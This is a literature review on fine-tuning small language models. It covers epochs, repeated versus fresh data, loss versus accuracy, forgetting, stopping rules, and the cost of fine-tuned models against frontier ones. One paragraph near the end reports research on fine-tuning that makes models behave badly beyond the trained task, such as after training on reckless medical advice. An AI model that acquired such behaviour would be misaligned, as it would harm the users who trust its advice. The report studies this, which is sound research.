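Nair and Tao (2026) warn in *The Fine-Tuning Trap* that full fine-tuning harms models with fewer than 300 million parameters. They trained five models on 10,000 word problems from OrcaMath. Only one, SmolLM2 135M, was below that size. Its accuracy on OrcaMath fell from 6.0% to 4.8%, while its GSM8K score stayed at 1.4%. This is weak evidence of harm, because the model solved so few problems to begin with that its accuracy had little room to fall.

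Full fine-tuning lowered SmolLM2 360M's OrcaMath score from 11.5% to 9.2%, while LoRA raised it to 14.8%. For Qwen2.5 0.5B, both methods raised scores by about 11 points on OrcaMath and three or four on GSM8K. In the two largest models, of 1 and 2 billion parameters, full fine-tuning did better than LoRA on both benchmarks.

Nair and Tao also report that full fine-tuning reduced Qwen2.5 0.5B's score on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems with varied wording, from 2.3% to 0%. The percentages suggest a test of 300 problems, so the drop would be only seven problems. A model that solves 36% of GSM8K should solve far more of these easier problems, so the SVAMP scores probably reflect an issue with the answer format.

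They attribute the failures in the smallest models to unstable training that overwrites earlier knowledge. Another possibility is that full fine-tuning undertrained the models. They used a tenth of LoRA's learning rate for it, and the training loss for SmolLM2 135M levelled off at 0.82, compared with 0.74 for LoRA. They did not report trying other rates. LoRA is a sensible first choice for models below half a billion parameters, but this experiment does not show that full fine-tuning has to fail at that size.

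### Results by kind of transfer

The changes below are in percentage points. They are measured against the Instruct version of the model for altered arithmetic, and against the same model before training in all other rows.

| Transfer to | Training task | Test task | Model and method | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New items | GSM-∞ arithmetic | GSM-∞ | Qwen3 0.6B, SFT | +74.9 |
| New items | GSM-∞ arithmetic | GSM-∞ | Qwen3 0.6B, RL | +62.1 |
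| New items | Nine altered rules | Negative answers | Qwen2.5 7B, SFT with QLoRA | +55.1 |
| New items | Nine altered rules | Swapped digits | Qwen2.5 7B, SFT with QLoRA | −21.4 |
| New items | OrcaMath | OrcaMath | SmolLM2 360M, full fine-tuning | −2.3 |
| New items | OrcaMath | OrcaMath | SmolLM2 360M, LoRA | +3.3 |
| Related benchmark | OrcaMath | GSM8K | Qwen2.5 0.5B, LoRA | +3.6 |
| Related benchmark | Eight altered rules | Swapped digits, left out of training | Qwen2.5 7B, SFT with QLoRA | −25.5 |
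| Related benchmark | Maths with traces | MATH500 | Qwen3 14B, SFT | +17.3 |
| Related benchmark | Maths with traces | MATH500 | Qwen3 1.7B, SFT | −2.7 |
| Different reasoning | Maths with traces | GPQA Diamond | Qwen3 14B, SFT | +21.5 |
| Different reasoning | Maths with traces | GPQA Diamond | Qwen3 1.7B, SFT | −4.9 |
| Different reasoning | Maths with short human solutions | LiveCodeBench | Qwen3 14B, SFT | −17.1 |
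| Different reasoning | Countdown with traces | GPQA Diamond | Qwen3 14B, SFT | +11.2 |
| Different reasoning | GSM-∞ arithmetic | HotpotQA | Qwen3 0.6B, SFT | +4.3 |
| Different reasoning | GSM-∞ arithmetic | HotpotQA | Qwen3 0.6B, RL | +12.2 |
| Different reasoning | Chemistry without traces | GSM8K | Qwen3 8B, SFT with LoRA | down to 80% |
| Different reasoning | Sorting messages by intent | JevBench | SFT | −6.5 |

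## When do more examples or more training make a model worse?

"More data" can mean more passes over the same examples, new examples of the same task, or examples unlike the ones the model will be used on. Extra passes usually raise the validation loss after a few epochs, but accuracy on the trained task often stays level or keeps improving. The model tends to get worse at following instructions, at other tasks and at altered versions of the trained one. New examples of the same task do less harm, unless they state facts that are new to the model. Mismatched examples can make a good model worse no matter how many there are, as the large public reasoning sets did with Qwen3 4B Thinking.

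### Two epochs or eight

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) tests how extra passes over the training data affect performance on four tasks from customers of Baseten, an AI infrastructure company. The tasks are in customer support, leasing, security and document writing, and average answer length ranges from 130 to 3,000 tokens across them. For each training example, a model drafted an answer, a grader explained its faults, and the model revised it until it passed. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 of these examples for one, two, four or eight epochs (passes).

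Validation loss was lowest at about two epochs for both models and all four tasks, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. It then rose steadily up to eight epochs, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. But the quality of the answers, which GPT-5.5 judged by each customer's criteria, stayed level or improved over the same eight epochs, so stopping at the lowest loss would not have made the answers better.

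O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that the judge applied the same criteria that the training answers had to meet. A model that closely imitates its training data will therefore score well, and the judge could miss some of the drawbacks of memorising it.

### Why loss and accuracy come apart

Suppose a maths problem has two correct solutions that begin differently. After two epochs, a model gives the two beginnings probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. More training on examples of the first kind changes these to 0.99 and 0.01. If the reference solution in the validation set begins the second way, the loss on that beginning rises from $-\ln 0.4$, about 0.9, to $-\ln 0.01$, about 4.6, even though the model still reaches the right answer using the first solution.

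*Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (Ruan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains the split in much the same way. The training loss raises the probability of the token used in the example and lowers the probability of every alternative, including valid ones.

On tasks with a single correct label, a model's growing confidence in its mistakes has the same effect. A wrong answer has a loss of 2.3 if the model gave the right one a probability of 0.1, and 6.9 if that probability was 0.001. In *Switchcraft* (2026), a small classifier's validation loss was lowest at the fourth or fifth epoch, but its F1 score kept rising slowly and levelled off between the seventh and twelfth.

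Loss is still useful for other choices, such as learning rate and batch size. When O'Neill and colleagues varied these two settings and kept the model and method fixed, runs with lower loss generally produced answers that were judged better, with rank correlations between loss and judged quality from −0.38 to −0.88. They also used loss to compare LoRA precisely with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning reached a loss at least as low in all 72 comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement over the untrained model. On the judged tasks, LoRA was as good or better.

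### What the extra epochs cost

The eight-epoch models were worse at following instructions. O'Neill and colleagues measured this with IFEval, a set of prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum length. Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter models scored 0.78. The worst case was full fine-tuning of Qwen3 8B on the support task, where the score was 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight.

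IFEval scores fell with more epochs in about half the combinations of model, method and task. In the others, they fell by the second epoch and then stayed flat. LoRA did not prevent the drop. A bank that always uses the same prompt might never notice the drop, but it would if it later asked the model to answer in Spanish or give a reason for its answer.

Training on any one customer's task also lowered the model's score on each of the other three, by 0.05 to 0.44 on a 0-to-1 scale. Scores on the trained task rose by 0.32 to 0.66, except in leasing, where the untrained model was already good. Some of this specialisation is the purpose of fine-tuning, but using one fine-tuned model for several tasks is a poor idea unless the training data covers all of them.

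The learning rate causes part of the damage. Training programs normally lower it gradually. When O'Neill and colleagues kept it constant for eight epochs, validation loss was about the same as with the usual schedule, but the IFEval score was 0.15 instead of 0.39. This was a single run, though the result agrees with other work. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) found that large and small learning rates produce qualitatively different models even at the same training loss, and they connect this difference to forgetting.

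Ren and colleagues extended their maths training to 16 epochs to see when it would do harm. Scores held or kept improving with a moderate learning rate that fell during training. When the rate was instead held constant, some out-of-distribution scores fell late in training. Doubling that constant rate made even the maths scores fall and the answers grow longer again. O'Neill and colleagues chose their learning rates in one-epoch runs, so training for eight epochs might have done less harm at a lower rate.

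### Fresh examples instead of repeats

Two epochs on 5,000 examples take as many training steps as one epoch on 10,000. O'Neill and colleagues used this to compare repeated examples with new ones on three of the tasks. Using new examples instead of repeats lowered the validation loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Going from 10,000 to 15,000 examples with the same number of epochs lowered the loss in all 18 comparisons, by 5.9% on average, although the models with more data also trained for more steps. Even with more data, four epochs gave a higher loss than the better of one and two epochs in every case.

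The benefit of fresh examples depended on the task and hardly at all on the model's size. Going from 5,000 to 15,000 examples, with one epoch of training in each case, cut the loss by about 20% in leasing and 8% in security for Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

These results are all for loss, which the same experiments had shown to be a poor guide for choosing the number of epochs. The researchers used only 50 task examples to evaluate each model trained on more data, so the standard error is about six or seven points. That is too large to tell whether fresh examples also improved the answers.

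### Sixteen passes over 400 reasoning traces

Repeating reasoning traces during training can work far better than adding new ones. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained base models on traces of up to 10,000 tokens. They used one trace per update and varied the number of different traces while keeping the number of updates fixed. They tested the models on GPQA and the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems.

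For the same number of updates, Olmo3 7B scored higher after repeated passes over a smaller set of maths traces than after one pass over a larger set. With 6,400 updates, it averaged 26.1% after 16 passes over 400 traces and 10.6% after one pass over 6,400. With 25,600 updates, it averaged 24.1% after four passes over 6,400 traces and 13.3% after one pass over 25,600.

The next table is for a more varied set of traces and 51,200 updates. It shows average accuracy in percent.

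| Passes | Different traces | Olmo3 7B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Repeating the same traces eventually hurt both Qwen models, and Qwen3 4B lost more than half its peak score. Because the number of updates was fixed, the models trained for the most passes also saw the fewest different traces, so either the extra repetition or the smaller set of traces could have caused the decline.

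The title of the paper overstates the case against fresh data. A single pass was not enough to learn from the traces, but with 16 passes over each set, going from 400 to 1,600 maths traces raised Olmo's score from 26.1% to 35.5%. When the teacher was the weak Qwen3 0.6B, the same increase left the score at about 21%, so the benefit of more traces depended on their quality.

Kopiczko and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best for one epoch on 51,200 traces, which should have favoured the single epoch. Their result also fits what Ren and colleagues found earlier, that eight epochs on 2,500 traces beat one epoch on 20,000.

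### Explaining the conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Kopiczko and colleagues also saw validation loss rise with more passes, while accuracy improved. Both studies therefore suggest that rising loss is a bad reason to stop training. It is still unclear why extra passes helped a lot with reasoning traces but little with the customers' tasks.

Longer answers alone do not explain it, because the document-writing answers average about 3,000 tokens and their validation loss was also lowest at about two epochs. Batch size is also an unlikely cause. According to *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), overfitting usually starts between the second and fourth epochs, and very large batches may delay it, but Kopiczko and colleagues used only one trace per batch.

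A better explanation is that the model learns to finish reasoning within the length limit, here 30,000 tokens. A model that is still reasoning at that limit gets no credit. The table shows results in percent for Olmo3 7B on GPQA after 51,200 updates.

| Passes | Different traces | Answers finished | Correct among all | Correct among finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 30.8 | 13.3 | 43.0 |
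| 4 | 12,800 | 61.6 | 28.2 | 45.7 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.6 | 40.0 | 40.6 |

Overall accuracy tripled, but accuracy among finished answers hardly changed, so most of the gain appears to come from finishing more answers. Some may also come from better reasoning, because the model trained with one pass probably finished the easier questions more often, and accuracy held steady when nearly all questions were finished.

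The reason repetition teaches a model to finish is less clear. All three models trained on the same number of endings, 51,200, because every trace has one. Kopiczko and colleagues don't settle the cause, but they found that models trained with more passes concentrate their probability on fewer continuations. Such a model may be less likely to wander while it writes thousands of tokens. A model that already follows instructions and writes 200-token replies to customers doesn't have this problem, so extra passes should help it less.

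The two studies also differ on side effects. Kopiczko and colleagues found that repeating 200 traces lowered the MMLU score less than the same number of updates on fresh traces. But their MMLU test compares the probabilities of the listed answers and doesn't require the model to write anything, so it would not show whether a model had stopped following instructions. Base models are also less able to follow instructions to begin with, so they have less of that ability to lose.

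### High scores on the familiar test

More training can lower a model's accuracy on variants of a test even when its accuracy on the test itself holds steady. Ruan and colleagues call a model over-memorized when it still scores well but assigns a low probability to the reference solutions. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on 100,000 maths problems derived from GSM8K and MATH. The model's perplexity on GSM8K, the exponential of the average loss per token, was about 4.5 times as high after ten epochs as after three. The table shows accuracy in percent.

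| Test | 3 epochs | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.6 | 76.4 |
| GSM8K with a neutral opening sentence added | 74.1 | 72.4 |
| TabMWP, word problems about tables | 67.1 | 63.6 |
| MMLU, science and technology subjects | 17.9 | 12.0 |
| Average of six out-of-distribution tests | 60.2 | 58.1 |

The losses are small, and TabMWP and MMLU account for most of the drop in the average. The MMLU scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so they may reflect the format of the answers more than knowledge of science. The evidence for robustness problems is a difference of one or two points between two checkpoints.

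The over-memorized models also gave less varied answers, a firmer result because it held for three model families with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Less variety reduces the benefit of sampling several answers and choosing the best. Longer training also made it easier to tell whether a problem had been in the training set. An attack based on the model's loss separated training problems from others with an AUC of 0.585 after three epochs and 0.722 after ten, where 0.5 is chance. A bank that trains on real customer messages therefore has a reason to avoid unnecessary epochs even if accuracy does not suffer.

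An older experiment found a clearer loss. In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) joined GSM8K problems in pairs so that the answer to the first becomes a number in the second. In one pair, the model first works out that there are six female unicorns in Scotland. That six becomes the size of Peter's locker in cubic inches. Peter's locker is a quarter the size of Zack's, which is half the size of Timothy's, and the model has to find the size of Timothy's, which is 48 cubic inches.

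A model that solves 90% of the first questions and 90% of the second ones should get about 81% of the pairs right. Hosseini and colleagues subtract this product from the actual score:

$$\Delta = S_{\text{comp}} - S_1 \times S_2$$

Most models of the time had an accuracy on the paired questions, $S_{\text{comp}}$, below $S_1 \times S_2$, the product of their accuracies on the separate questions. The gap was largest for small and cheap models. The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 2 27B on the GSM8K training problems. Between 100 and 400 training steps, its accuracy on the ordinary test continued to rise, but its accuracy on the pairs fell.

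This happened with both human-written solutions and the model's own correct solutions, though training on the model's own gave better results on both tests. The only saved checkpoints were from steps 50, 100 and 400, so the best point for the pairs could lie anywhere between 50 and 400. Each training problem had only one question, and the model may have overfitted to that format. Someone who monitored only GSM8K would have chosen the model that was worse at the pairs.

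### When 240 facts were better than 1,920

New examples can make a model worse at answering factual questions. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, fine-tuned Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on questions about places, which the models had to answer from memory. The researchers first tested how well each model knew each fact by asking it to complete 21 differently worded sentences several times. They sorted the facts into five groups by the share of correct completions, then trained on one group at a time for one epoch.

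Performance in the Llama 3 models peaked at 240 examples, whichever group they came from, and tended to fall with more. These are the test scores in percent for one set of Llama 3 8B models:

| Correct completions before training | 240 examples | 1,920 examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 45.0 |
| Up to 25% | 58.0 | 52.4 |
| 25–50% | 59.3 | 58.8 |
| 50–75% | 59.1 | 57.7 |
| Over 75% | 54.0 | 55.2 |

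The losses were large only for facts the model knew poorly or not at all, and the score rose slightly with well-known facts. The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 14%, appears to come from comparing 1,920 unknown facts with 240 half-known ones. For unknown facts alone, the drop averaged about nine points.

After training on 1,920 facts it had not known, the model could recall only about 17% of them. It also correctly answered 83% of test questions about facts it had known well, compared with 93% for the model trained on well-known facts.

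Training had evidently disrupted the model's access to facts more than it had erased them. When Ye, Yang and colleagues restored the original values of the 20% of weights that had changed most, the score after training on 1,920 unknown facts rose from 45.0% to 54.8%.

The Llama 2 models peaked at other numbers of examples, so 240 is not a general optimum. At eight examples per update, 240 examples give 30 updates and 1,920 examples give 240 updates, so the model with more data also trained for longer. The losses on unknown facts still give the bank another reason to keep its price list in the prompt.

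### Are small or large models more prone to overfitting?

The evidence conflicts on whether larger or smaller models are more prone to overfitting. Ruan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters with LoRA and found that test perplexity rose most in the larger ones, which they attribute to a greater capacity to memorise. O'Neill and colleagues found that validation loss climbed faster for Qwen3 1.7B than for the 8-billion-parameter models. They suggest that a smaller model learns all it can from the data sooner.

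The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement. Ruan and colleagues found that larger models did best with lower rates, so comparing all sizes at the same high rate puts the larger ones further above their best rate. O'Neill and colleagues found one LoRA rate that suited every size, but when they tripled it, the larger models became unstable first. The two studies also cover different model sizes and tasks. Neither shows that accuracy on the trained task fell more in the models whose loss rose more.

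In the reasoning experiments, Qwen3 4B's accuracy peaked at eight passes through the training data and Qwen3 8B's at 16, and the smaller model's fell much further afterwards. It had memorised its training traces sooner, but Kopiczko and colleagues had also trained it at a learning rate 1.5 times as high. A small model may still overtrain even though it has less room to memorise, and the number of epochs that suits a larger model may not suit it.

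### Choosing a stopping point

No formula gives the right number of epochs in advance. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) derives an optimal stopping time that favours few epochs, but it cannot be computed in practice. The number has to be chosen by measurement instead, and the results depend on what is measured. Ruan and colleagues compared two common rules on maths, for LoRA and for PiSSA, a variant that starts from the main components of the original matrices. Accuracy is in percent.

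| Method | Rule | Epoch chosen | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | lowest validation perplexity | 2 | 51.7 | 70.6 |
| LoRA | highest validation accuracy | 9 | 53.0 | 67.9 |
| PiSSA | lowest validation perplexity | 2 | 48.5 | 65.5 |
| PiSSA | highest validation accuracy | 10 | 51.4 | 65.5 |

With LoRA, the later checkpoint scored 1.3 points higher on familiar problems but 2.7 points lower on unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) ones. With PiSSA, it scored three points higher on familiar problems and no lower on unfamiliar ones. In both cases, the best out-of-distribution score came after the first epoch. Ruan and colleagues recommend training for one to four epochs, or picking the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy among those whose perplexity is still within a chosen limit.

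For tasks with short answers, two epochs are a sensible start. The bank could train separate models for one, two and four epochs and have each label a few hundred held-out messages. It should also test them on messages that differ from the training examples in ways it expects to see, such as containing two requests, and on a few dozen prompts with changed instructions. With 200 held-out messages and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is nearly three percentage points, so if the scores are closer than that, the model trained for fewer epochs is the better choice.

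Separate runs are better than checkpoints from one long run for comparing numbers of epochs. Two epochs into an eight-epoch run, the learning rate is still high, but a two-epoch run would have lowered it by then, so the checkpoint may look worse than the final model from a two-epoch run.

Training can also end too early, especially when the data contains rare or difficult cases. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) reports that, on tasks a fixed schedule had left partly unlearned, accuracy rose by 1.0 to 1.9 points when epochs were added until validation results stopped improving.

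Training on reasoning traces takes more passes over the data, and validation loss is little help in choosing how many. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest tracking how often the model's most likely next token matches the training trace. The two Qwen models did best when this share reached 96% to 98%, and got worse after it reached 100%. The share of answers that finish within the length limit is another useful check, and it requires no labels. If RL fine-tuning will follow, an earlier checkpoint may be better. In *SignalReasoner* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model did noticeably worse after RL when it started from the final SFT checkpoint than from an intermediate one.

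Stopping training early cannot make up for unsuitable data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examines fine-tuning that makes models behave badly outside the trained task. With a dataset on code security, the bad behaviour usually appeared near the end of training, and stopping earlier avoided it in 71% of cases while keeping at least 90% of task performance. In models trained on reckless medical advice, it appeared after about 39% of the training on average, and no stopping point avoided it while keeping 90% of task performance.

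When an early checkpoint does better on unfamiliar problems and a late checkpoint does better on familiar ones, averaging their weights is worth trying because it needs no further training. Ruan and colleagues averaged the weights from the third and tenth epochs of their Llama model. The averaged model scored 78.5% on GSM8K and 61.4% on the six out-of-distribution tests, and both scores were higher than those of either checkpoint.

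## Does fine-tuning a small model still pay against the frontier models of 2026?

Fine-tuned models matched or beat the best prompted models in several tests from 2026, although one of them was not small and another was trained on far more than a few thousand examples. Prompted models did better on other tasks. When the two are about equally accurate, the choice depends on speed and cost. Caching and falling prices have made training harder to justify at low volumes.

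### Screening content at Airbnb

Before publishing content, Airbnb checks whether it violates the company's pricing and payments policy. The check runs thousands of times a minute and has to return a score within 200 milliseconds. Gibson and Elmalaha report in *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost* how Airbnb fine-tuned Gemma 4 E2B, an open-weight model with 2 billion effective parameters, for this task. Training on hundreds of thousands of examples from Airbnb's users raised the model's F1 score from 0.563 to 0.902 on 10,000 held-out examples.

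With a 400-word prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol caught 96% of the violations, and 82% of the items it flagged were real violations, for an F1 of about 0.88. A 2,700-word prompt with worked examples added one to three points to the scores of the proprietary models that generate text, so the best of them roughly matched the fine-tuned model. The scoring also slightly favours the fine-tuned model, because its F1 uses the cut-off that worked best on the test data, while those models gave only a yes-or-no verdict. Gibson and Elmalaha found nearly the same ranking by accuracy.

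The fine-tuned model's clear advantages were speed and cost. It typically answered in 35 milliseconds, and 99% of its answers came within about 85 milliseconds. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 typically took about 900 milliseconds. At thousands of requests a minute, the frontier models cost roughly a hundred times as much as the single rented GPU that ran the small model. Below 15 to 30 requests a minute, the frontier models were cheaper.

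Airbnb does not sell the internal tool it used for training, so it has less to gain from the result than a vendor would. But the training set was about a hundred times larger than the ones this report mainly covers, and the test does not show how the model would have done with a few thousand examples.

### Financial documents at Bridgewater

The hedge fund Bridgewater wanted a model to sort documents the way its investors do, such as by judging whether a news article matters to an investment professional. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, from June 2026, describes how Bridgewater's AIA Labs approached six such tasks. Versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini averaged about 50% accuracy with a simple prompt. Instructions written by Bridgewater's experts raised them to the mid-70s, and the best reached 78.2%. A model trained for these tasks reached 84.7%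 at about a fourteenth of the cost per task.

Outside contractors first labeled the documents, and they made many mistakes. Bridgewater trained a model on these labels, ran it on the same documents, and sent the investors the cases where the model's output differed from the labels. This saved a lot of expert time, although it would miss any wrong labels the model had learned to reproduce. The report does not give the number of examples.

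The trained model was Qwen3 235B, which has about 17 times as many parameters as the largest models this report counts as small. The method also went well beyond SFT. It used RL fine-tuning together with on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and a teacher model assesses how probable they are. For each answer, the training reward was

$$r = \text{reward} - \beta \cdot \operatorname{avg}\left(\log p_{\text{student}} - \log p_{\text{teacher}}\right)$$

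The average is over the answer's tokens, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the teacher. The teacher was an earlier copy of the model. Every 20 steps, the current version replaced the teacher if validation accuracy had reached a new high.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B before training | 44.8% |
| Basic RL fine-tuning | 73.5% |
| Best prompted frontier model | 78.2% |
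| Full method | 84.7% |
| Full method, without distillation | 72.4% |
| Full method, with the tasks mixed in each batch | 72.2% |
| Full method, with a simpler RL loss | 74.6% |
| Full method, with the untrained model as a fixed teacher | 81.6% |

Basic RL did worse than the best prompted model, and so did three of the four versions with one component removed. A company with equally good labels and a standard training recipe might therefore have ended up with a model that did worse than a well-prompted frontier model. Better instructions improved the frontier models by about 25 points, roughly four times the trained Qwen model's lead over the best of them.

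The rival models got expert instructions and automatic prompt optimisation, but the report mentions no labelled examples in their prompts. Such examples might have helped, because the investors found their own judgment hard to put into words. The comparison is also not independent, as The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out. Thinking Machines sells Tinker, the service Bridgewater used to train the model, and Bridgewater has an interest in showing that its investors' judgment is valuable.

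### A very small chess model

In *When Smaller Models Win*, an essay that O'Reilly republished in August 2026, Rosenblat (2026) argues for specialised models by noting that chatbots often make illegal chess moves, while the chess program Stockfish beats any human player on an ordinary computer. Stockfish searches through possible moves and is not a fine-tuned language model, so this comparison provides little evidence about fine-tuning.

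Rosenblat also trained a 15-million-parameter language model from scratch on a Mac mini, rather than fine-tuning an existing one, and it correctly predicted a human player's next move 27% of the time. The experiment shows that one can train a tiny model at home, but it gives no evidence on whether such a model beats a frontier model, because no prompted model was tested on the same task. Predicting what a person will play is also a different task from playing well.

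### Tests on other tasks

Academic tests give mixed results. In *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, Huynh and Pham (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 9,997 Reddit posts to predict whether each came from a forum on anxiety, depression, bipolar disorder or suicidal thoughts. Its F1 score for anxiety was 0.812, compared with 0.806 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.846 for Claude Sonnet 5, both prompted without examples. A specialised classifier with 110 million parameters, trained on all 29,558 posts, scored 0.831.

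About 69% of the anxiety posts contain the word "anxiety" or a variant of it. Huynh and Pham deleted these words and retested every model except Claude. The fine-tuned Qwen model's score fell by 25.4 points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 8.6. The two had scored almost the same on the original posts, so the prompted model, Luna, was much better at recognising anxiety in posts that didn't name it. An organisation looking for people who don't name their anxiety would have picked the wrong model from the original test.

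In the relation-extraction test by Christou and Tsoumakas, an older type of classifier trained on the same task also beat the frontier models, so the small model's advantage came from having task data. Their fine-tuned models led GPT-5.4 by about eight points on literary texts labelled by people. The lead was far larger on those labelled by GPT-4o, but part of that performance may come from matching the way GPT-4o labels text.

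Whether a fine-tuned small model beats a frontier model can depend on the base model. *Architecture-Sensitive Supervised Fine-Tuning for Screen-Conditioned Action Prediction* (2026) tested models on describing what a person is thinking while looking at an app or website. After training on 13,796 examples, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had no examples in their prompts, by about 0.30 on a scale of similarity to the reference answers. Gemma 4 26B, trained with the same data and recipe, scored 0.441, below GPT-5.5's 0.482 and Claude's 0.459.

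Prompting is the better choice when the fine-tuning data comes from a different kind of task. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) recommends prompting a large model to grade answers in areas the training data does not cover. In essay scoring, *When Rubrics Change* (2026) reports that fine-tuned open-weight models did about as well as GPT-5 mini and approached larger proprietary models.

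### How many queries pay for the training?

Let $F$ be the one-off cost of fine-tuning, and let $c_{\text{large}}$ and $c_{\text{small}}$ be the costs per query of the two models. Training has paid for itself after

$$N = \frac{F}{c_{\text{large}} - c_{\text{small}}}$$

queries. Suppose the bank puts 10,000 tokens of demonstrations in each prompt, followed by an instruction and a customer message of 200 tokens in total. Assume that a frontier model costs $3 per million input tokens. Claude Haiku 5.5 is a cheaper rival at $0.10. For both, cached tokens cost a tenth as much, in line with the discounts of a tenth of the input price or less that *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* reports for several 2026 frontier models. The fine-tuned model needs only the 200 tokens, and a hosting service charges $0.10 per million for it.

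One frontier query then costs $0.0306 without caching and $0.0036 with it. A Haiku query costs $0.00102 without caching and $0.00012 with it, and a query to the small model costs $0.00002. The table gives the number of queries needed to recover three values of $F$.

| One-off cost | Frontier model | Frontier, cached | Haiku 5.5 | Haiku 5.5, cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 560 | 4,700 | 17,000 | 170,000 |
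| $2,000 | 65,000 | 560,000 | 2 million | 20 million |
| $11,000 | 360,000 | 3.1 million | 11 million | 110 million |

The lowest cost covers only the training run for a 4-billion-parameter classifier. It comes from *How to train your own Jev for $17* (2026) by Together AI, which sells the training service. The middle value assumes a few days of an engineer's time. The highest is an estimate of what human labels cost in a 2023 Walmart project described in *Best of Both Worlds* (2026). The fine-tuned classifier there scored 96 and GPT-3.5 scored 79, but running GPT-3.5 on about 10,000 survey answers cost only $16 to $44. Labels are often the largest expense, though the bank should not count any that it would need anyway for the prompt or for testing.

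With caching, training takes about nine times as long to pay off against the frontier model and ten times as long against Haiku. In practice the discount may be smaller. Gibson and Elmalaha assumed that 71% of input tokens were cached, which was more than they observed. At that rate, a frontier query would cost about $0.011, three times the figure in the table's cached column. The calculation also leaves out the cost of output, so training pays off sooner if the large model writes a long reasoning trace before each answer.

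A company that rents a GPU pays for it even when there are no queries. At a rent of $h$ per hour and $q$ queries per hour, the cost per query is $c_{\text{small}} = h/q$. *AgentFloor* (2026) uses $2.50 an hour for an H100, a fast data-centre GPU. At that rent, the GPU is cheaper than the cached frontier model only above 694 queries an hour, or about 12 a minute, and cheaper than cached Haiku only above about 350 a minute. At 1,000 queries an hour, the company saves $0.0011 per query over the cached frontier model, so it would recover $2,000 after 1.8 million queries, or about 11 weeks.

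Very large users can recover the cost of fine-tuning quickly. *How Intercom Cut $250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Qwen* (Bronsdon, 2026) reports that the customer-service company Intercom was spending $250,000 a month on one summarisation task before it switched to a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. If the switch saved even half of that, a $100,000 project would have paid for itself within a month.

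Many users could also save money without training anything. On a set of medical questions, *From Small to Large* (2026) reports a cost of $0.32 per thousand correct answers for DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, and $3.29 for GPT-5.6 Luna, which was only about one point more accurate. In *AgentFloor*, Gemma 4 26B without fine-tuning matched GPT-5 on tasks that require software tools and cost about a third as much on a rented GPU. In *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, Nambiar (2026) adapted the instructions to each cheaper model on a banking benchmark and, in one version, sent difficult cases to a larger model. The reported costs exclude developer time, as does the $17 price of a training run.

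### Falling prices

The main objection to fine-tuning is that large models improve and get cheaper so fast that they soon overtake a tuned one. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about $0.30 per question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for $0.0004 per question. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models threaten the frontier companies less than it seems, because frontier models are becoming smarter and cheaper.

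If that rate applied to the bank's task, it would limit what training could ever save. Let $B$ be what the bank would pay for the large model per year at today's prices, and suppose the price falls by a factor of $k$ each year while the number of queries stays the same. The bank's total spending from now on is

$$\int_0^\infty B\,k^{-t}\,dt = \frac{B}{\ln k}$$

For $k = 13$, this is $0.39B$, or less than five months of spending at today's prices, and training cannot save the bank more than that.

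A million queries a year to the cached frontier model cost $3,600. At constant prices, the bank would recover $2,000 in training costs in under seven months. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the bank would save at most $1,400 in total and never recover those costs. Even at that rate, Intercom, with a bill of $3 million a year, could have justified spending up to about $1.2 million on a project, less the cost of running the small model.

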